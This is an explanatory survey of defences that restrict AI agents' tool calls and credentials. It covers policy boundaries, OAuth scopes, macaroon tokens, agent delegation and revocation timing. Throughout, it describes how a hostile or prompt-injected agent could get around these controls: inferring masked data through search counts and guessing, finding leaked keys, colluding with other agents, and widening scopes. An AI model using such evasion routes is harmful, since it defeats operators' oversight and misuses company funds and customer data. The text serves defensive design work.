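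### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, stage by stage

In August 2026, Millstone and colleagues published a reference monitor for tool calls called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). "Out of band" means that the policy stays on a channel the agent cannot reach. The design assumes the model is untrusted.

OBPE uses two layers of policy. The owner of a data source writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do there. The builder of a particular agent can add an agent policy that narrows those permissions.

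Suppose the company's finance department owns the ticket and refund systems. Its policy lets agents read up to 200 tickets at a time from three support projects, including the complaint, the order and the customer's email address. It also lets them refund up to $100. The support agent's own policy lets it read only the complaint and order, from up to 50 kitchen project tickets at a time, and refund up to $50. The boundary handles each call in six stages.

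1. **Identify the agent.** The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the call's arguments, and the boundary uses it to select the agent policy.
2. **Translate the call.** A program called a connector turns the call into typed objects, which are the agent, the action, the resource and the records and fields involved. For the kettle refund, it looks up ticket 4417 and finds that it belongs to the kitchen project. The connector must get this from the ticket system, never from the model.
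3. **Decide.** Every call starts out denied. An owner rule can permit it, and a rule in either policy can then tighten the result to "deny" or "defer", which holds the call until someone or something outside the model decides on it.
4. **Narrow the request.** If the model asks for all open tickets, the boundary adds the condition that they belong to the kitchen project and lowers the maximum to 50. The $38 refund needs no change.
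5. **Execute.** The boundary sends the call to the server, using a credential that the model never receives.
6. **Filter the response.** The boundary drops any records the policy does not cover, then removes fields, then masks sensitive patterns in the remaining text. It finally cleans up the surrounding message, and only the result enters the model's context.

In the last stage, the boundary has to select records before it removes any fields, because the selection rule may need a field that the agent must not receive.

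In Cedar, the authorisation language that OBPE uses, the agent's refund limit could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless {
  resource.project == "kitchen" && context.amount_cents <= 5000
};
```

A conventional program evaluates the rule and always gives the same answer for the same call and facts. It refuses a refund of $5,000, or one on a ticket from another project. But it permits a $38 refund on ticket 4471 that was meant for ticket 4417 if both tickets belong to the kitchen project.

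A boundary could reduce an $80 refund to $50 instead of refusing it, but that would be a poor choice here because the customer would receive the wrong sum and the model might report the original one. Millstone and colleagues allow such reductions only where the connector's schema declares which direction is safe, and neither schema they released does. They also want operators to show the responsible user any change the boundary makes to a write.

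### Why an agent policy can only narrow the owner's

Let *T*(*S*) be the set of exchanges that the owner policy *S* allows alone, counting both calls and responses. Let *T*(*S*, *A*) be the set that remains after adding the agent policy *A*. The central guarantee is

*T*(*S*, *A*) ⊆ *T*(*S*)

or, in words, that an agent policy never allows anything the owner policy would have refused. It holds because the boundary combines limits only in ways that cannot produce a looser one.

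| Limit | Owner policy | Agent policy | Combined | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Three | Kitchen | Kitchen | Both conditions must hold |
| Tickets per call | 200 | 50 | 50 | The smaller number |
| Fields | Complaint, order, email | Complaint, order | Complaint, order | Only fields on both lists |
| Refund | $100 | $50 | $50 | The smaller number |

If a careless builder gave the agent a refund limit of $500, the combined limit would still be $100. Mathematicians call this kind of combination a meet. Adding a restriction to a meet can never enlarge the result. Agent rules can only add restrictions and cannot supply the initial permit, so the owner's policy already allowed every exchange that remains. The order in which the boundary applies the rules doesn't affect the result, just as order doesn't matter when finding the smallest of several numbers.

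The proof rests on five conditions.

- The platform supplies the agent's identity, and every request and response passes through the boundary.
- The boundary denies any call that no owner rule permits. The rules, the credential and any outside facts stay fixed while it works out a decision.
- Each stage keeps its meaning. Adding a filter to a query, for example, must mean that a record has to satisfy both filters. A connector that cannot guarantee this must refuse the call.
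- Changes to a write go only in a safe direction. The boundary may drop a field only if leaving it out keeps the stored value as it was.
- A held call sends nothing to the server, and an approval covers only the exact call that the boundary stored.

The guarantee does not ensure that the owner chose well. If the finance department types $1,000 when it means $100, the boundary will enforce $1,000. The guarantee also does not cover masking, because no one can rank every possible rewriting of free text as wider or narrower than another.

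### Results on mock systems

Millstone and colleagues tested the design on 71 tasks with mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two widely used work-tracking systems. They ran each task three times under each of 17 conditions, for 3,621 trials in all. Each condition paired a set of safeguards with one of four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A trial counted as a trace failure if the logs showed that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer or a forbidden change went through. Another language model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

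| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same prompt plus boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Fulfilled without a failure or disclosure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

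The prompt made agents more discreet in what they said but barely changed what they read or did. A second language model that reviewed the agent's messages did little better. It read each message after the tools had returned data or made changes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models, the trace-failure rate was 58.6% under review and zero with the boundary.

The tasks came in 35 clusters of related scenarios. One cluster had 12 tasks, and 23 had only one each. When every cluster counts equally, the boundary reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. This is a better estimate than counting every task equally, because variations on the same scenario are not independent tests. No cluster did worse with the boundary, though 11 showed no difference.

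Part of the fall in fulfilment from 79.1% to 60.9% was deliberate, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy denied or held, so an agent behind the boundary could not fulfil them. Fulfilment was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where the boundary was supposed to trim the exchange, and 90.0% on the five where it was supposed to leave the exchange unchanged. Five tasks are far too few to show how often such a boundary would obstruct ordinary work, which a company would most want to know before installing one.

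In 116 trials of the main comparison, a fault in the mock systems made them mishandle a query after the boundary had added its own filter. In 65 of those trials, they applied a broader filter than they should have, which broke the proof's condition that a record must satisfy both filters. Excluding all 116 trials changed the main estimate only slightly, to 40.5 points. The tests ran over ordinary web requests and did not cover MCP's own transport or streamed responses.

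The agents were ordinary models not known to scheme. In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that adapted its requests to each reply. It caused trace failures in 173 of 231 completed runs with the prompt alone, and in 2 of 227 with the boundary. The zero for forbidden changes is the result most likely to hold for a hostile model, because fixed rules blocked those calls, although no finite test can establish that the true rate is zero. Protection against inference will probably hold up least well, since a model trying to get hidden data would look for ways to deduce it.

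### What filtering cannot hide

Across 1,065 trials with the full boundary, four final answers contained an exact email address that the boundary had removed from everything the model received. The agents had inferred the addresses from a person's visible name and the company's usual address format. Some gave the address while explaining why they would not disclose it. No filter failed, and a stricter filter on the address would not have prevented the disclosures.

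Another agent found a hidden email address by using search counts. The boundary masked the email field in responses but still let the agent search on it. A search for addresses containing "@partner" returned a count of two, and searches for "yara" and "singh" returned one each. The server ran these searches against the real addresses, so the counts revealed the masked information. The trace measure recorded no failure because no exact value appeared. Database researchers showed in the 1970s that a series of permitted statistics can expose one person's record in the same way.

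A hostile model could do this systematically. Suppose the support agent cannot read the last four digits of a customer's card but can search by them. It could check whether the number is below 5000, then below 2500 or 7500, and so on. Each search halves the remaining possibilities, so 14 searches can find any of the 10,000 possible numbers (2¹⁴ = 16,384).

Removing a field guarantees only that its value is missing from one response. Noninterference, a stronger property, requires that everything the agent can observe be the same whatever the hidden value is. OBPE does not claim this property. Millstone and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several ways to reduce the leakage of hidden values, including rounded counts, a minimum number of records per answer and a limit on related queries.

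Letting the agent search only on fields it may read would be a simpler way to protect the card digits. The boundary's own filters must still be able to use hidden fields, so that the boundary can select records by project or owner. A guessable address is harder to protect, so it may be more practical to assume the model can guess it and restrict which addresses the agent's email tool can send to.

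Filtering can also mislead an honest agent. If the boundary hides tickets that a customer filed in other projects, the agent may conclude that the customer has never complained before. A notice that some records are missing would prevent this mistake, but it would also reveal that the records exist.

### Who writes the rules

People must write OBPE's policies in advance, and they cannot foresee every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules for each task. When the employee asks the agent to sort out ticket 4417, the policy-writing model might permit only `read_ticket` on that ticket. After `read_ticket` returns the complaint, the model might propose also permitting a refund of up to $38.

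A conventional program called a solver then compares the two policies. The new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. The refund permission allows something new, so a person or a rule written in advance must approve it. In tests, only 6% of updates widened the policy. The rest narrowed it or left it unchanged.

Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, with little effect on legitimate tasks. These runs automatically approved every change that widened a policy, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

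*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results might cause an update to relax them. The solver now prevents updates from relaxing policies silently, but the protection depends on the judgment of whoever approves the changes.

The design is even weaker if the model is hostile. Shi and colleagues assume an honest user and an outside attacker, and in their main tests GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. A hostile policy writer could make the first policy too broad, and the solver would have no earlier policy to compare it with. People can add fixed rules that the model's policy cannot override. But where those rules neither allow nor forbid a call, Progent follows the model's policy, whereas OBPE denies any call that the owner has not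 permitted. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it also does not check calls to tools built into the agent.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lets anything the agent reads inform it, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action. If a customer writes in a ticket that refunds should go to a new account, the ticket does not authorise the agent to send them there. AIRGuard reduces each call to a capability, a target, an expected effect and the content that most influenced it, and checks whether an existing grant covers them. It also estimates the call's risk. A high estimate can lead to a stricter outcome, such as asking the user or running the action in isolation, but a low one does not permit a call that falls outside the grant.

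In one test, a package of instructions for editing a presentation included a script that would have added a hidden note. The agent had permission to read, write and reply but not to run programs, so AIRGuard blocked the script, while two competing defences allowed it.

This strictness also led agents to complete fewer harmless tasks. On DTAP-150, a set of 150 tasks that use MCP tools, AIRGuard reduced successful attacks from 22% to 4% with GPT-5.4-mini, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 86% to 75%. Across four models, the drop in completion ranged from 11 to 18 points. Putting the same policy in the prompt did not lower completion, but it reduced successful attacks only to 17%.

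Qin and colleagues also examined 17 attacks that succeeded despite AIRGuard in a second set of tests. In 11 of them, the guard failed to identify the decisive action as risky, which is a serious weakness against a hostile model. Tracing an action to the content that influenced it would also help less against a scheming model, whose reasons need not come from anything it has read.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) defends against malicious tool authors. The system gathers evidence about what each tool actually does from its description, its source code, its requests to the operating system and trial runs. Engineers write rules by hand in a logic language, and the system applies them to this evidence to decide whether to admit a tool and, later, whether a call suits the current task.

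With all the evidence, the rules rejected seven of eight malicious tools, but they also rejected two of eight harmless ones and restricted the other six. Leaving out the source code improved overall accuracy from 81% to 88%. The code exposed how much power the harmless tools had, and an administrator's tool can have much the same powers as malware. On individual tasks, the rules judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. But Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so this result is weak evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar cases.

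| Design | Who writes the rules | What it checks | Effect on legitimate work | Assumed adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBPE | The data owner; the agent's builder can only narrow them | Calls, arguments, returned records and fields | Unclear, because only five tasks needed no intervention | The agent, whatever the cause |
| Progent | A language model, within any fixed human rules | Tool names and arguments | Little or no loss | An outsider who plants text |
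| AIRGuard | Derived from the user's task and a trusted policy | Capability, target, effect, source and earlier actions | 11 to 18 points fewer harmless tasks completed on DTAP-150 | An outsider who influences what the agent reads |
| ToolGuardian | Engineers, by hand | Evidence about tools, task permissions and combinations of calls | Two of eight harmless tools rejected, six restricted | The author of a tool |

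Each group tested its design on different tasks, so the figures cannot be used to rank the designs. OBPE divides authority in the way that best suits an operator who distrusts the model, because no language model writes or applies the policy. Progent's solver could still be useful in such a system for checking policy changes that people propose.

### Limits on totals and sequences

Rules for single calls put no limit on the total. Stopping forty permitted refunds of $50, or $2,000 in all, requires a rule with a memory. For a daily limit *L*, the boundary permits a refund of amount *a* only if

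*a* + (total refunded in the past 24 hours) ≤ *L*

If *L* is $500, the agent can issue ten $50 refunds before the boundary refuses the next one. It could still refund $2,000 in just over three days, so a daily limit mainly gives people time to notice.

The total has to come from a record that the model cannot write, and the boundary has to update it carefully. Suppose the total is $450 and two $50 refunds arrive at the same moment. If the boundary checks both against $450, it permits both, and the total reaches $550. Millstone and colleagues therefore require the boundary to decide such calls one at a time, against a single agreed history. The total also becomes uncertain when a refund server stops responding, because the boundary can't determine whether the payment went through. The cautious approach is to count the refund before sending it and subtract it only after the server confirms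 that it did not pay.

Someone must also decide whose refunds count toward the limit. If each copy of the support agent has its own $500 daily allowance, ten copies can give away $5,000 a day. A company-wide limit prevents this, and a second limit for each customer makes it harder to direct the money to one accomplice.

These limits are less well tested than rules for single calls. Millstone and colleagues describe a rule for totals, but their released code does not run it. They say their company's production system does, but they report no results. Amazon's AgentCore Policy, a commercial service, can evaluate earlier events and totals over a period, and Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond their release.

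Some harmful combinations depend on the order of calls, not on a total. In one of ToolGuardian's examples, an agent reads customer records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools are harmless and each call is acceptable, but the two calls together could move private records to an outside service. AIRGuard keeps a running record of actions to catch similar patterns, such as reading a secret and then contacting the network.

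Ravindran and Deochake tested such rules by removing them from a version of their system written as ordinary code. Without them, this version still handled all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but it wrongly allowed four of the eight scenarios that combined several calls.

However, rules about sequences can block harmless calls too. A rule that forbids web searches after the support agent has read a ticket would stop it from sending a customer's address to a search company, but would also stop it from looking up the kettle's warranty. This is because the boundary tracks only whether the model has read the ticket, not which parts of it, if any, went into the search.

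## Credentials and delegation

An agent that finds the refund server's key can bypass the policy boundary. A designer who distrusts the model must therefore also decide which credentials the model can reach, how much each one permits and how long it lasts.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how teams give agents long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get a prototype working. Many of these keys sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post warns that even an agent with strict permissions may "find orphaned credentials to escalate privileges."

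### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its authority without leaking it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The operators let the compiler write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

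The compiler acted for two parties, and its requests to open files did not specify whose authority applied. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants access to it. If customers had been required to supply a capability for the output file instead of its name, a customer without access to the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

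The support agent is a deputy of the same kind, because it spends the company's money based on text that customers write. It might pick the wrong ticket because that text confused it or, if the model is scheming, on purpose. Capabilities help in both cases, because an agent that holds a capability only for ticket 4417 cannot pay out on ticket 4471.

MCP's documents use Hardy's term "confused deputy" for a narrower problem. Some MCP servers pass requests on to another company's service using one fixed client ID. An attacker with a stolen authorization code could use such a server to get an access token without the user's consent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires these servers to get the user's consent separately for each client that registers itself automatically. The deputy here is the server, and the rule does not prevent an agent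 from misusing access the user actually granted.

### What OAuth checks

MCP handles credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Support for it is optional. When the support agent's client first contacts a refund server that uses it, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names the responsible authorization server, which issues tokens.
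2. The client opens a browser page where the employee logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorization server returns a short code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client names the refund server as the token's intended recipient.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request.

In a well-built host, the model takes no part in these steps and never sees the token. Local servers that communicate over standard input and output instead take credentials from their environment, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). An agent with command-line access under the same user account may be able to read them there.

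Four checks matter most for a designer who distrusts the model.

| Check | What it stops | What a hostile model can still do with a valid token |
|---|---|---|
| Audience: a server accepts only tokens issued for it | Someone using the refund token on the payroll server | Anything the token permits on the refund server |
| Scopes: a token lists the kinds of access granted | Calls outside those kinds | Refund the wrong ticket, as often as the server allows |
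| Step-up: a client asks for more scopes when it needs them | Broad access from the start | Attempt calls that trigger requests for more access |
| Issuer validation: the client checks which authorization server answered | A dishonest authorization server obtaining another one's code or token | Everything it could do before |

The audience rule also forbids a server from forwarding the client's token to another service. If the refund server needs to call a bank, it must get a separate token. The rule limits the damage from a careless or hostile server and stops a model that has obtained one token from using it on other services.

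Scopes are usually short strings such as `refunds:write`, which contain no amount or ticket number. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express finer limits, and NIST's post mentions it as an answer to coarse scopes. MCP's authorization rules do not build on that extension, so a company that wants the $50 limit in the token has to arrange that itself.

Step-up authorization can widen an agent's access over a long session, even though it is meant to keep access narrow. When a server rejects a call for lack of scope, the client requests the new scopes together with all those it requested before. An agent that starts with `tickets:read` might add `refunds:write` and later `customers:read`, and its token would then cover all three even if the current task needs only the first. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that keeping the earlier scopes suits long-running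 work. With an untrusted model, it would be safer to get a fresh token for each task and keep a fixed list of scopes that the host will never request. The specification permits both measures, since it lets clients handle a scope error in other appropriate ways.

An agent can also receive too many scopes at the start of a session. If the server's first refusal does not state which scopes the call needs, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to cover only basic functions, but a developer who publishes every scope the server has will give each new agent all of them.

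To validate the issuer, the client records the name of the authorization server it contacted and compares it with the name in the reply. If the server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check, though the maintainers expect to require the name later. The model takes no part in this exchange, so the check does not depend on the model or restrain it.

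Tabata counts six authorization changes in the July revision and notes that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. OAuth's designers worked for years on the problem of tokens being obtained by the wrong party. In this case, the right client presents the right token to the right server, but the employee never wanted the request made.

### Permissions that follow trust

A company typically fixes an agent's permissions when the agent logs in, but the agent's trustworthiness changes with what it reads. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 80 papers, calls this a mismatch between trust and authorization. The survey found that existing defences concentrate on what the agent believes and intends, and neglect the point at which the system grants permission.

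They propose that permission should depend on a ratio:

safety margin = (trust in the agent's beliefs × trust in its intention) ÷ risk of the action

The system would carry out an action if its margin is high, ask the user if it is middling, and refuse if it is low. For example, with trust scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a risk of 0.5, the margin is 1.44. If the agent then reads a suspicious ticket and trust in its beliefs drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the margin falls to 0.64, and a refund that would have gone through automatically would need the user's approval or be refused.

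This is a reasonable response to an outside attacker, the adversary the survey assumes. The trust scores are the weak point against a scheming model, because a model that hides its aims will look trustworthy until it acts. A company could still use the ratio to tighten permissions, as long as a high score never raises a fixed limit.

The survey also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. Such a program would also solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program finishes. Arbitrary agents therefore cannot be certified in advance, but this does not show that fixed permissions cannot work, as the survey claims, because a server can still block a forbidden action when the agent attempts it. The refund server, for example, can reject a $5,000 refund without predicting what the model will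 do.

### Keeping the credential away from the model

The most direct protection is to keep credentials where the model cannot read them, as OBPE does. For agents that run code, a separate program called a broker can hold the credentials. The agent sends its request without a key, and the broker checks the request, adds the key and forwards it. Project Navi, a small company that responded to a NIST consultation, proposed such a system for coding agents. It runs the untrusted agent, the broker and the program that carries out privileged actions in three separate containers.

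A broker is itself a deputy. If it holds a key to every project and adds that key to whatever the agent requests, the agent can do everything the key allows without seeing the key. The broker therefore has to choose a credential that fits the current task, based on a record the model cannot write.

NIST's post advises companies to give each agent its own identity, bound to the person or system that operates it. If the support agent logs in with the employee's credential, the refund server cannot apply a lower limit to the agent than to the employee, and its records will attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

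**Short lifetimes** limit how long a leaked token is useful. MCP's rules recommend short-lived access tokens but don't specify a duration. A credential should last about as long as its task, but NIST's post observes that some teams create agents for a few minutes' work without shortening their credentials' lifetimes to match.

**Sender-constrained tokens** are useless to anyone who only copies them. MCP's standard tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) instead ties the token to a private key. For each request, the client uses the key to sign a short statement containing the web address, the request method, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. If the support agent pastes its token into a customer's ticket, the customer can't use it without the key.

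The DPoP private key must also stay outside the model's environment, or the agent can leak it along with the access token. Even then, DPoP proves only which program sent the request. The signed proof does not cover the request body, where MCP puts the ticket and the amount, so the same proof would be valid for a $38 or a $50 refund sent to the same server. If the harness signs whatever the model asks for, a hostile model can send harmful requests without access to the key.

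### A token that can only get weaker

A capability token is a credential that contains its own limits. One well-known format is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014). Any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon without contacting the server that issued it, but nobody can remove them.

The method uses HMAC, the keyed checksum described earlier. Suppose the refund server has a secret key *k* and issues a token for task 81, in which the employee asked the support agent to resolve ticket 4417. The server writes four restrictions into the token. The harness then adds two more and passes the token to a separate payments agent so that it can issue the refund.

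| Added by | Text | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Refund server | `task-81` | t₀ = HMAC(*k*, text) |
| Refund server | `action = issue_refund` | t₁ = HMAC(t₀, text) |
| Refund server | `project = kitchen` | t₂ = HMAC(t₁, text) |
| Refund server | `amount_cents <= 5000` | t₃ = HMAC(t₂, text) |
| Refund server | `time < 14:10` | t₄ = HMAC(t₃, text) |
| Harness | `ticket = 4417` | t₅ = HMAC(t₄, text) |
| Harness | `amount_cents <= 3800` | t₆ = HMAC(t₅, text) |

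Each tag serves as the key for the next. The payments agent receives all seven lines of text but only the last tag, t₆. When it asks for the refund, the server does the following:

1. It starts from *k* and recomputes the tags in order, using the lines it has received.
2. It compares its final tag with the one in the token and rejects the request if they differ.
3. It checks every restriction against the actual request. The action must be a refund, the ticket must be 4417 and belong to the kitchen project, the amount must satisfy both limits, and the time must be before 14:10.

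The payments agent cannot delete the last line and still make a valid token, because that requires t₅, which it cannot compute from t₆. If it changes 3800 to 5000, the server's final tag no longer matches. It can add a line permitting $500, but this has no effect because the two lower limits still apply. The token therefore narrows in the same way as OBPE's agent policies.

Weakening a macaroon is voluntary, so a model that holds the t₄ token can pass it on unchanged. The harness must therefore keep that token to itself and add the restrictions, and it should take the ticket number from the employee's request. If the model chose the ticket, the token would enforce the model's choice. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, although a restriction can require proof of a particular key. As with MCP's `requestState`, the server must record each use to prevent a second refund on the same token.

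Checking a macaroon requires the secret root key *k*, and anyone who has *k* can also create new tokens. This is acceptable when one company runs everything. When tokens pass between companies, a format with public-key signatures, such as the open-source Biscuit, lets a server verify tokens without being able to issue them.

The main alternative to macaroons is to have the authorization server issue a new, narrower token for each hop. This adds a network request per hop, but gives the operator a central record of every delegation and a chance to refuse it. Macaroons are faster and keep working when the authorization server is down, but the issuer may not learn who has a token until somebody uses it. For an operator worried about its own agents, the central record is probably worth the delay.

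The policy boundary already checks amounts and projects, but limits in the token still apply if an agent finds a way around it, because the refund server checks the token no matter how the request arrived. The drawback is that the company must keep two sets of limits consistent.

### Delegation between agents

The payments agent in this example belongs to the same company. Agents from different companies can hand each other work through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, which lists what it can do and how callers must authenticate. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives messages or finished work.

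A2A lets the receiving agent identify its caller, but the receiver's own rules determine what that caller may do. The two sides arrange credentials outside the protocol, and the caller sends them in standard HTTP headers. The receiver then works with its own access to tools, which may be much greater than the caller's. Suppose a support agent that may refund $50 asks a finance agent that may refund $1,000 to "make this customer whole". The finance agent could then use its own authority to issue a refund that the support agent may not, just as the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" used its own authority to overwrite a billing file for a user who had no access to it.

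For authority to shrink at each hop, the receiver has to act within the overlap of two sets of permissions:

authority for the task = what the caller may delegate ∩ what the receiver may do

With the t₆ token attached to the task, the refund server would limit the finance agent to $38 on ticket 4417, but only if the agent uses that token instead of its own. The agent's harness should enforce this, and the server can help by refusing the agent's general credential for work that came from another agent. NIST's post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the original authorization along a chain of calls and help narrow it at each step.

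A2A also lets a receiver pause a task and ask for further authorization. A person or fixed policy should answer the request, as with step-up in MCP. If the calling model can answer it, two agents can widen their joint authority by asking each other.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Narrow tokens do not prevent two agents from combining their legitimate permissions. Suppose the support agent can read customers' addresses but cannot email anyone outside the company, while a marketing agent can send such emails but cannot read tickets. If the two can exchange messages, together they can send addresses to strangers. A rule that tracks one agent's sequence of calls would miss this, because neither agent's record contains both the read and the email.

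*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. The method is to draw a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads. If two agents can message each other directly, the arrow runs both ways, because even a one-way delegation returns results that can influence the sender. The analysis then treats each agent as having the permissions of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

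To keep the graph manageable, Parisel drops arrows between agents whose permissions lie close together in the organisation. The distance between two resources is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. In a worked example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top. Two highly sensitive resources in those departments are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart, which Parisel adopts as the threshold. Two such resources within the same small unit of Finance, at depth 3, are only about 0.014 apart.

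The analysis raises a warning if connected agents meet one of three conditions:

- An agent that can approve access can influence the agent that receives it.
- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- Between them, the connected agents can reach two areas that the company wants to keep separate.

The second condition arises in the worked example when one agent writes evidence to a review queue and a second agent reads the queue to decide whether to release something to the first. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they let the first agent control what the second sees.

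The method has a serious gap when applied to refunds. Suppose the support agent sends its evidence to an approval agent that can authorise refunds above $50, and both work only with systems inside Finance. Their permissions lie well below the threshold of 0.21875, so the analysis drops the arrow between them and raises no warning, even though the support agent could persuade the approval agent to authorise large refunds. Distance on an organisation chart is a poor measure of how much money is at stake. A company could lower the threshold, but then it would have many more arrows to review.

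Counting every reachable permission also overstates the danger in many cases, as Parisel acknowledges, because an agent that can send a message does not necessarily control the recipient. If all of a company's agents share one message channel, every agent may appear to hold every permission. The method is theoretical, and Parisel illustrates it with an invented example but reports no trial on a real company's permissions. Its most practical rule, which requires little of the mathematics, is to list the pairs of agents that are allowed to influence each other and remove every other link.

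### How long a stopped agent keeps its power

The Agentic AI Foundation describes an OAuth grant as "authority on loan, never authority transferred." How quickly revoking a grant takes effect depends on how servers check tokens.

Many servers verify a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. A token with a lifetime of *L* can therefore keep working for up to *L* after the company decides to stop the agent, and for *L*/2 on average if the decision comes at a random moment. Active revocation shortens this delay because the server checks with the authorization server, on every call or every few seconds, that the token is still valid.

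Suppose the support agent has its token in hand, turns hostile just after receiving it and issues one $50 refund per second. With no limit on the total, the worst cases after the company orders a stop would be:

| How the refund server checks tokens | Power remains for up to | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after one hour | 3,600 seconds | $180,000 |
| Expiry after five minutes | 300 seconds | $15,000 |
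| Asks the authorization server, reuses the answer for 10 seconds | 10 seconds | $500 |
| Asks on every call | No further calls | Refunds already under way |

A daily limit of $500 would cap the loss in every row, which is a good reason not to rely on revocation alone. Checking tokens with the authorization server on every call slows each request and makes the refund server depend on that server, so a company might check tokens for payments this way and let tokens for reading tickets expire.

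Expiry gives no protection if the agent's client can renew the token. OAuth clients often hold a refresh token that lets them do this, so the company has to cancel that as well. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time it is used, which helps to detect a thief who uses an old copy. It does not help to detect a misbehaving agent that renews its own access in the normal way.

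If the credential never leaves the boundary, stopping the agent is much simpler, because the boundary can refuse the next call. Tokens that the agent has already delegated remain a problem. With macaroons, every weakened copy contains the original identifier, so the refund server can disable all the copies at once by blocking `task-81`. The 14:10 expiry also applies to every copy. When an authorization server issues a new token for each hop, it must not give the new token a later expiry than the old one. Otherwise two agents could keep a grant from expiring by passing it back and forth.

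When an A2A agent belongs to another company, the caller can ask it to cancel a task and can revoke the tokens the caller supplied. The caller cannot revoke the other company's own credentials or take back data it has already sent.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US government has begun to develop guidance on these questions but has not yet produced a finished design. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples from commercially available products. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify and authorise agents, audit their actions and limit prompt injection. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference session listing *Advancing Standards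 for Agent Identity*.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post about agents, followed on 27 October. By mid-November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI") still described the demonstration as a potential project, and the centre was taking comments on a rolling basis.

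The proposal focuses on agents inside a company. External agents from untrusted sources are out of scope for now, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The proposal therefore does not yet address the A2A case, in which a company cannot inspect the other agent's harness and must rely on the limits in the token.

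## Separating planning from execution and tracking data

Tokens and boundary rules limit which calls an agent can make, but they do not record where the values in a call came from, such as which parts of a ticket ended up in a web search. To track this, trusted code attaches a provenance label to each piece of data, recording where the data came from and where it may go.

Labels are hard to maintain once data enters a language model, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the input shaped the output. The safe assumption is that the output depends on everything the model has read. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid much of this problem by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the work, but both assume that this model is honest.

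### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, extends a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that cannot call tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that CaMeL's designers found in this pattern. If the quarantined model looks up a colleague's email address in a document, planted text can make it return an attacker's address, and the privileged model will then send a file there without having read the planted text.

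CaMeL catches this by tracking where the address came from. An employee's request to sort out ticket 4417 would go through these steps:

1. The planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but no tickets.
2. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It labels each tool result with its source and permitted readers.
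4. When the program needs to understand some text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, together with the type of answer the program expects.
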